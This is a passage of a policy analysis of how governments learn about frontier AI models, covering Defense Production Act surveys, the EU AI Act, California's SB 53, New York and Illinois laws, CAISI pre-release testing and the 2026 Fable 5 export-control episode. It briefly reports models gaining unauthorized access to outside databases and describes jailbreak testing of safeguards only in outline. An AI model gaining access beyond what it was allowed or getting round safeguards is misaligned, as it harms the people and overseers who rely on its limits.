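The legal objection to the rule is that it stretched a wartime statute. Section 705 helps the government find out what industry can supply, whereas a permanent duty to hand over safety tests of a commercial chatbot looks a lot like regulating the chatbot. A survey that BIS launched with the Pentagon in November 2026 is closer to the ordinary use of the power. It asks roughly 500 manufacturers which testing costs and delays hold back 3D printing for the military, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). Disputes about the Act's reach also arise outside AI. Some members of Congress objected when the Biden administration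 used it to expand clean energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

BIS could reasonably reply that the Act lets the president judge what information is necessary, and that it defines national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related activity". Armed forces are adopting AI, so a study of the defense industry can hardly leave out the companies that build the best models. This argument works well for questions about clusters and the security of weights. It is weaker for the test result a risk monitor most needs, which is whether a chatbot can help a novice with a pathogen, because that result has little to do with what industry can supply.

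The complaint about burden is less convincing, given how few hours BIS expected the reports to take. Companies that had already answered the survey would have reported only what had changed, or sent a short confirmation if nothing had. They would have had only seven days to clarify a technical answer, but BIS offered extensions.

Data security is a more serious worry. BIS would have gathered the locations of the largest American clusters, descriptions of how each company protects its model weights, and test results showing which models are good at dangerous tasks. Foreign intelligence services would want this information, and the confidentiality rule only restricts officials from publishing it; it does not prevent theft. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and was still asking for advice on how to store it when it proposed the rule.

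The two-stage design would have helped a little to protect sensitive information, because the quarterly email could have been short and BIS could have chosen a safer channel for the detailed answers. Section 705 also allows inspections, so BIS could have left the most sensitive records with the company and sent officials to read them there. This would have kept those records out of a central file and let officials check the originals, but it would have taken more staff time.

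### The revocation

Trump's revocation ended the instruction to collect reports. Later that month he signed Executive Order 14179, which describes some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed his advisers on science, national security, and AI and crypto to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of maintaining American AI "dominance", or propose to do so. Until these changes were final, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed.

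BIS never finalized its rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. The executive order was revoked 101 days after the comment period ended. The January 2024 survey was the only compulsory collection that BIS described when it proposed the rule. In the terms Whittlestone and Clark used in 2021, the government had taken a measurement but had not started monitoring.

Executive Order 14179 gave no specific instruction about the answers that companies had already sent. The Defense Production Act, rather than Biden's order, keeps those answers confidential, so the revocation did not make them public. They would be of limited use to a monitor now, since hardly any model had passed the threshold when companies sent them.

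After the repeal of Biden's order, the Commerce Department no longer had instructions to require developers to report planned training runs, who held their model weights, red-team results or large computing clusters. Voluntary testing agreements survived the repeal, but companies can leave them.

In 2026 the White House again sought early information about frontier models, mostly through voluntary requests. A June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A second order and an industry accord followed in September. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

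The administration had still not published its AI framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework restored any of the 2023 duties.

The closest recent measure to Biden's cloud duty is a November 2026 export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centers have to check who owns or controls their customers. Like the cloud duty, the rule responds to foreign developers training on rented American technology. But it works mainly through export licenses, and BIS doesn't mention reports on individual training runs in its summary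 of the rule.

### The power that remains

The revocation did not affect section 705. BIS holds that power under the 2012 order and used it to launch the 3D printing survey nearly two years after Biden's order was revoked. Although the federal government stopped demanding the reports, BIS could apparently send AI developers another survey without a new law or rule, as it did in January 2024.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress let those provisions lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and Section 705 is not among them. BIS therefore seems to have had no power under Section 705 to make a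 company answer during the lapse.

Congress revived the Act in November 2025, but only until January 30, 2026. It then extended the Act to September 30, as the Congressional Research Service's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended it again, to December 11, 2026. Trump signed that bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of early December 2026, the power still exists but will expire within days unless Congress renews it again.

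### What an executive order can and cannot secure

An executive order was a fast way to begin. BIS had sent companies a compulsory survey within 88 days of Biden signing the order, and Congress would have struggled to agree on a definition of a frontier model in that time. The order was a good stopgap until Congress passed a law, but Congress did not pass one in the nearly 15 months the order was in force.

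Ending the duty was even easier, because Trump needed no vote, hearing or comment period. A final BIS rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, since agencies usually have to follow a formal process to repeal a regulation. But the rule probably would not have kept the reports coming. Executive Order 14179 told agencies to grant exemptions while they worked on repeal, so companies might have stopped filing long before the rule was repealed.

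Companies had no right to refuse to report under the 2023 executive order, but the government stopped asking for the reports. A body responsible for warning when a trigger is met therefore needs protection against this as well as against companies refusing to answer, which is the usual worry. Otherwise, a president who finds its warnings inconvenient can end the reports they depend on.

The best protection is a statute that requires the agency to collect the reports. The Defense Production Act only permits the president to ask for them. That permission remained in force after the change of president, but BIS collected no further reports under Biden's order. The requirement should also have no expiry date, or at least one many years away. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to advance a bill that would extend the Act's expiring powers to September 30, 2031. An extension would prevent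 another lapse for BIS like the one in 2025, but it would not require any president to use the survey power on AI developers.

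## What the EU and three US states make developers disclose

Since the federal reporting scheme ended, the main disclosure requirements for developers in the West have come from the European Union and three US states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four laws require developers to report serious incidents, but most of the disclosures are routine documents that companies owe whether or not an incident occurs.

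### Early notice in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives a monitor the earliest warning of the four. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training compute passes the EU's upper threshold. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of the developer learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission asks developers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts.

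A developer that decides on April 20 to start a large run on May 1 would have to notify the Commission by May 4, three days into the run. Under the quarterly rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the first notice of that run would have been due on July 15.

The word "known" is the weak point, because a developer could say that it did not know the run would pass the threshold until it had approved the last part of the budget. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer could also argue that a model meant only for its own staff needs no notice.

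The notice contains little beyond the information needed to show that the model meets the test. In it, the developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk group, leaving out trade secrets.

The technical documentation that Article 53 requires is much more detailed. Developers must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training time, compute and energy use. For systemic-risk models, it also covers test results and red-teaming. An official could roughly repeat the calculation from parameters and training tokens to check whether the developer's compute figure makes sense. But according to the Act's preamble, the duties on general-purpose models apply once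 a model is on the market, so the AI Office may struggle to get the documentation during training.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the Act's safety duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

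Signatories promise the AI Office two documents. The first is a safety framework describing how the company will assess and limit severe risks across its models. The company has to finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The second is a report on the individual model, covering its test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. This report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The public gets summaries of both documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

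These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which are in a separate chapter of the Act.

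### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is organized around "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

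#### Published frameworks

Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including the company's use of outside testers, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of models used internally. It must also describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous.

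Those thresholds are the nearest thing to triggers in the state laws. But each company sets its own and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one, and SB 53 doesn't require it to tell the state on the day that happens. A company can also change its thresholds, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public may not learn of a looser threshold until a month after the company adopts it.

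#### Reports at release

A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company can put all of this in its system card, the document developers customarily publish with a new model.

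The report does not have to include training compute, the number of parameters or anything about the training data. So a California official could not work out from it whether a model was over the threshold, though a European official with the technical documentation could.

A company must report again when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. It describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Because developers retrain models frequently, this gives them a good deal of discretion over when to report.

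#### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the sharing is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no transparency report. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally.

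The California State Assembly analysis of the bill records that legislators removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with these confidential summaries to the office. That may well have been a good change, because a published summary of how an unreleased model might escape control could help an attacker.

The timing is a bigger problem than the secrecy. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", which the developer chooses and only has to give to the office in writing. A company could propose sending a summary twice a year, and the office would have to argue that this was unreasonable.

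The duty also covers less than it first appears to. Suppose a company finds on August 20 that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it lets only its own researchers use the model. If it sent its last summary on August 1, the next is due on November 1, 73 days after the discovery. Even that summary might omit the result, because it covers risk from internal use, and the company could reasonably conclude that its own vetted scientists will not make a pathogen. The danger comes from theft or a later release, which the summary does not have to discuss.

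SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it does not mention passing on internal-use summaries. It requires the office to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. An official who read an alarming summary might therefore need legal advice before alerting the federal government.

### New York and Illinois

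New York and Illinois took their definitions and most of their duties from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July, Illinois became the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In New York, companies will file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries become compulsory on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) fixes two of the weaknesses in California's summaries. It requires developers to get the office's agreement for any schedule other than every three months, and it allows the office to share the summaries with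 other government bodies.

In Illinois, companies will file with the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the requirements for a published framework and a yearly independent audit start on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency reports and internal-use summaries appear to be required from 2027, since the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for them. Large developers will have to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies' claims.

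The audit is new in US frontier AI law. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted version and send the state a redacted copy. Under the engrossed bill, officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. A private auditor paid by the company could therefore see more than the agency responsible for monitoring catastrophic risk.

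#### Registering the companies

New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without one. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contact people. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. The statement is valid for two years in New York and one year in Illinois, unless the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially.

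California's emergency office receives no list of the companies that must report to it, so it may not notice if one never files. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, and anyone who thinks a company is missing can say so. The listed companies also pay for the offices that supervise them, in shares the states set, which makes those offices less dependent on each year's budget.

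The statement describes the company, though, and does not mention training runs, so a developer can start its largest run ever the day after registering without updating anything.

New York could change this without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are modest, such as sending frameworks to the office, but the list is expressly open-ended. A rule requiring notice of planned training runs seems to fit the wording. Companies would probably challenge it in court, and they could point out that legislators copied a California law that doesn't require such notice.

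### When the information arrives

The table puts the routine disclosures roughly in the order in which they could reach somebody outside the company.

| What the developer discloses | When in the model's life | To whom | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois: disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Before developing, deploying or operating any frontier model in the state | Department of Financial Services; Illinois Emergency Management Agency | The list of companies is public |
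| EU: notice that a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk test | Before or during training, within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | Confidential, but the Commission lists the models |
| EU Code of Practice: safety framework | Within about five weeks of that notice | AI Office | Confidential; summary published if needed |
| Three states: frontier AI framework | Covers all of a company's frontier models; reviewed yearly | Everyone | Public, with redactions |
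| Three states: summary of risk from internal use | Every three months or on another schedule, including before release | State office | Confidential |
| EU: technical documentation | On request, with certainty only after release | AI Office | Confidential |
| EU Code of Practice: model report | At release, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | Confidential; summary published if needed |
| Three states: transparency report | Before or at release | Everyone | Public, with redactions |
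| Illinois: audit report | Yearly from 2028 | Everyone, with a copy to the state | Public, with redactions |

Only the European notice informs an authority about a particular model before it exists. The state frameworks and disclosure statements may be on file before a training run begins, but they don't show how many models the company is training. A state is likely to first learn of a specific model from an internal-use summary, if the company has written an assessment, or otherwise from the transparency report on the day of release.

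The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three state laws form a coherent regime surprisingly close to the EU's AI Act. That is fair as a description of what companies must write down, but it overlooks the difference that matters most to a monitor. EU regulators should know that a large model is coming, while California's will not.

The laws' political history probably explains the gap. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards, so requiring these documents changed little. Companies did not routinely announce their training runs, and no state required them to.

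*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument for making companies disclose their methods instead of dictating them, but it doesn't explain why disclosure should wait until release. If anything, early notice is more useful when the technology moves fast, since three months is a long time at the current pace. Requiring notice of a planned training run also wouldn't dictate how the company carries it out.

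### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's clearest effect so far has been to prompt more legislation. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, and they think California's experience could give Congress evidence for a federal policy.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more guarded about whether the law is giving California what it needs. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence, but big gaps remain. The state still has to work out which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They also want California to increase the number of people who can evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They note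 that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. The writers' varied experience with the subject gives some weight to their view that the basic choices are still open.

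Outsiders will find it hard to judge the confidential half of the law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly report using anonymized and combined information, but the report covers only critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require the office to publish even a count of the internal-use summaries it has received. California could easily fix this by announcing how many companies filed, how often, and how many summaries led officials to ask a question, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

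New York's office will have more freedom in what it reports. Its yearly report, starting in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with recommended changes to the law.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace these state laws with a single, light national rule. Congress considered blocking state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to pursue the same goal.

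The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, which also protects people from being made to speak. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

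Section 6 bears most directly on monitoring. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a statute with the same effect.

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do that. The FCC's power comes from statutes about telephones, broadcasting and other communications, so a company that wanted to stop filing with California because of an FCC standard would first have to persuade a court that Congress had given the FCC authority over AI models.

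The lawsuits would not be easy to win either. Trump argued that some state laws regulate business beyond their borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set conditions for pork raised in other states. The First Amendment argument looks stronger against the published frameworks than against the internal-use summaries, because the summaries are confidential and don't require a company to say anything to the public.

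#### The case for one rule

Trump's main complaint was that 50 different regimes make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI. He argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of laws has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies in the US.

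The law firm Goodwin (2026) counted more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration in the states this year, but most have nothing to do with frontier training. The argument that differing state laws burden start-ups is much weaker for the three laws that do. Start-ups seldom train models above the compute threshold, and the revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties. The three laws' definitions are also almost identical. Latham & Watkins told its clients that a company ready for California and New York would need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin.

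A better argument for a national rule is that state laws have limited reach. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model built and used entirely in Texas. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for military work. An emergency management office also may not be the right place to send a description of a model that can break into computer systems. A federal monitor could have intelligence analysts, secure storage and authority over the whole country.

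#### The states' reply

Supporters of the state laws say the laws largely agree with one another. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, reviewed AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for a federal framework. New York's move toward California's wording in 2026 is consistent with that finding.

The states have also left room for a federal system. California and New York can let a company meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can do the same for its whole law if the federal rule also requires independent audits. California and Illinois also keep rules uniform within their own borders by barring cities from writing their own frontier AI rules.

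For a monitor, the content of a national rule matters more than its uniformity. If Congress required only a public report at release and overrode state laws, officials would lose the internal-use summaries, which are the only routine filings in the US about models that are not on sale. If Congress also required notice of training runs, as the EU does, officials would know more than any state does now. The safest design would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, but advocates of a single rule want to avoid that.

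However, Trump's order says that the proposed statute should not override state laws on AI computing and data center infrastructure. A state law that required data center operators to report their largest clusters might therefore remain in force, even if the state's rules for developers did not.

#### Where the dispute stands

States kept passing laws after the order. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois passed a stricter law three months after that. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Goodwin describes it as building on the states' framework, which suggests that even a bill meant to set a national rule may keep much of what California started.

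No such bill had become law by mid-September, when *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no federal law aimed specifically at companies developing highly capable AI. The November elections have made a light federal rule harder to pass. Londono expects members of the new Congress to push for heavier regulation but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). If neither side compromises, developers will keep filing in California and begin filing in New York and Illinois in January.

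## Access by agreement before release and inside companies

The three state laws give officials documents that companies wrote about their own models, but none of the laws entitles officials to test an unreleased model. US and British officials do test such models, but only because the companies agreed to let them. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside their companies, again by agreement.

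### What the testers receive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests commercial AI models for the federal government. A developer usually gives testers remote access to a nearly finished model running on its own machines, so the weights stay with the company. The testers try to find out what the model could do without its safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

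To measure the model's full ability, testers need a version without its safeguards. If the customer version refuses to answer their questions about pathogens, they still don't know what it could tell a novice who found a way around the refusal, or a thief who stole the weights and trained the refusal away. NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so they may not always do so.

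Testers need the finished safeguards to measure the restraints. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show why the two tests differ, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one of the safeguards, a set of smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block replies that might help an attacker. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who narrowly evades them still gets nothing dangerous.

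A jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, can be trivial or very serious. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

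Testing an early version also leaves more time to respond to a bad result, but the result may become inaccurate if the developer then makes the model more capable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that US officials have encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense for deciding whether customers should get a model, but it is much too late for a monitor that also worries about internal use.

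### The US agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it published joint results with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

The agreements stayed in place after the change of president that ended the reporting requirement. The institute kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda record what each side intends to do, and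 usually neither side can enforce them in court.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. They also allow tests in classified settings, which is useful because realistic tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may draw on secret information. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

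By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that the companies had not released. If they all took place under the agreements, that is about two a month since August 2024. It's a good record for a voluntary program. But NIST doesn't say how many came before release, whose models they covered or what they found. A monitor would also want to know how many models the companies never submitted, and nobody has to keep that count.

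The agreements are also vague about what follows a bad result. NIST expects them to support "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI's scientists found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they could urge the developer to fix it, but the developer could release it anyway.

The program depends on its political leaders as well as the companies. CAISI's current director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

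### The British institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models before release and, like CAISI, relies on developers' consent. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the British government's role as more institutionalized than the government's role in the US framework. The British institute's main job is to test and study models, whereas the Trump administration has divided its reviews among several agencies.

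Having testers in two countries gives some insurance, because one government may keep testing if the other loses interest. But British testers' access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the wording of the ban covered British officials. Conner says it is an open question whether the federal framework that followed stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

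### The executive order of June 2026

The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In late May, Trump canceled a stricter version that he said could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. The earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to the privacy association IAPP. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a current adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, although others in the discussions wanted it mandatory.

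The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

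The 30 days count back from the release to partners, so officials may see a model well before the public does. But if a developer starts using a model internally on June 1 and sends it to partners on October 1, the government's access would begin on September 1 at the earliest, three months after the company's own researchers started using the model. The government would get no access to a model that the developer never releases.

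The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker would not qualify. The strongest general models tend to be good at both, and CAISI's own agreements cover national security risks more broadly. Still, a monitor should not have to rely on a model's hacking ability to find out about its knowledge of biology.

The order divides responsibility among several agencies and doesn't require any single one to raise the alarm if a test goes badly. The commerce secretary had already made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, but Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the scheme and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST.

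Secrecy is reasonable here because publishing a test would show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to pass it. But Levi and colleagues warn that secrecy also means a company may need staff with security clearances to understand its own result. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a state official reviewing a company's risk summary may never see them.

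*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the tests provide the structure a mandatory system would need, and are a better basis for one than Biden's order. This is partly right, because a measured ability is a much better trigger than a count of operations, which only suggests that a model might be dangerous. But a trigger also has to oblige someone to act, and under this order crossing the threshold leads only to an invitation to take part.

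#### The ban on licensing

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for this language. The concession was smaller than it seemed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a new law or an existing power, and the order invokes no such power.

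The promise also covers only that section of the order. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a government directive under export control law to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

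The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

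Anthropic then trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

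Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. If so, government testers thought well of the safeguards on a product that another part of the government had just forced off the market.

The most useful lesson for a monitor is that the government had access and power, but no one had agreed which finding would justify withdrawing the model. Officials had helped test the safeguards before launch, but the decisive information later came from another company rather than the testing program.

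Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A scale like this could become part of a trigger if the government also said in advance which score would make it act.

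### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it by early August, but the White House decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The publicly known details come from anonymous sources.

According to those sources, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the 30-day review. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions are reasonable, since companies are handing over some of their most valuable property.

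Excluding open models is harder to defend. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A government that tests only closed models could be surprised by an open model with an ability it had already judged too dangerous for general release.

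Even the companies that attended the early August meeting where officials presented the final rules have struggled to keep track of them. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the rules, so participants have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). One source said the definition of a new frontier model amounts to telling companies that they know one when they are making it. The same report found that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

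Semafor reported a worry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining. The government already has agreements with most of the leading developers. If the companies left out don't volunteer, it would miss the developers it knows least about.

### Can a company say no?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in late June, two weeks after the government acted against Fable 5. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

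Critics with very different politics reached the same conclusion about this sequence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that a supposedly voluntary program had turned out to be compulsory preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also described it as de facto licensing and warned that a president could secretly favor a friendly company or delay a rival's model.

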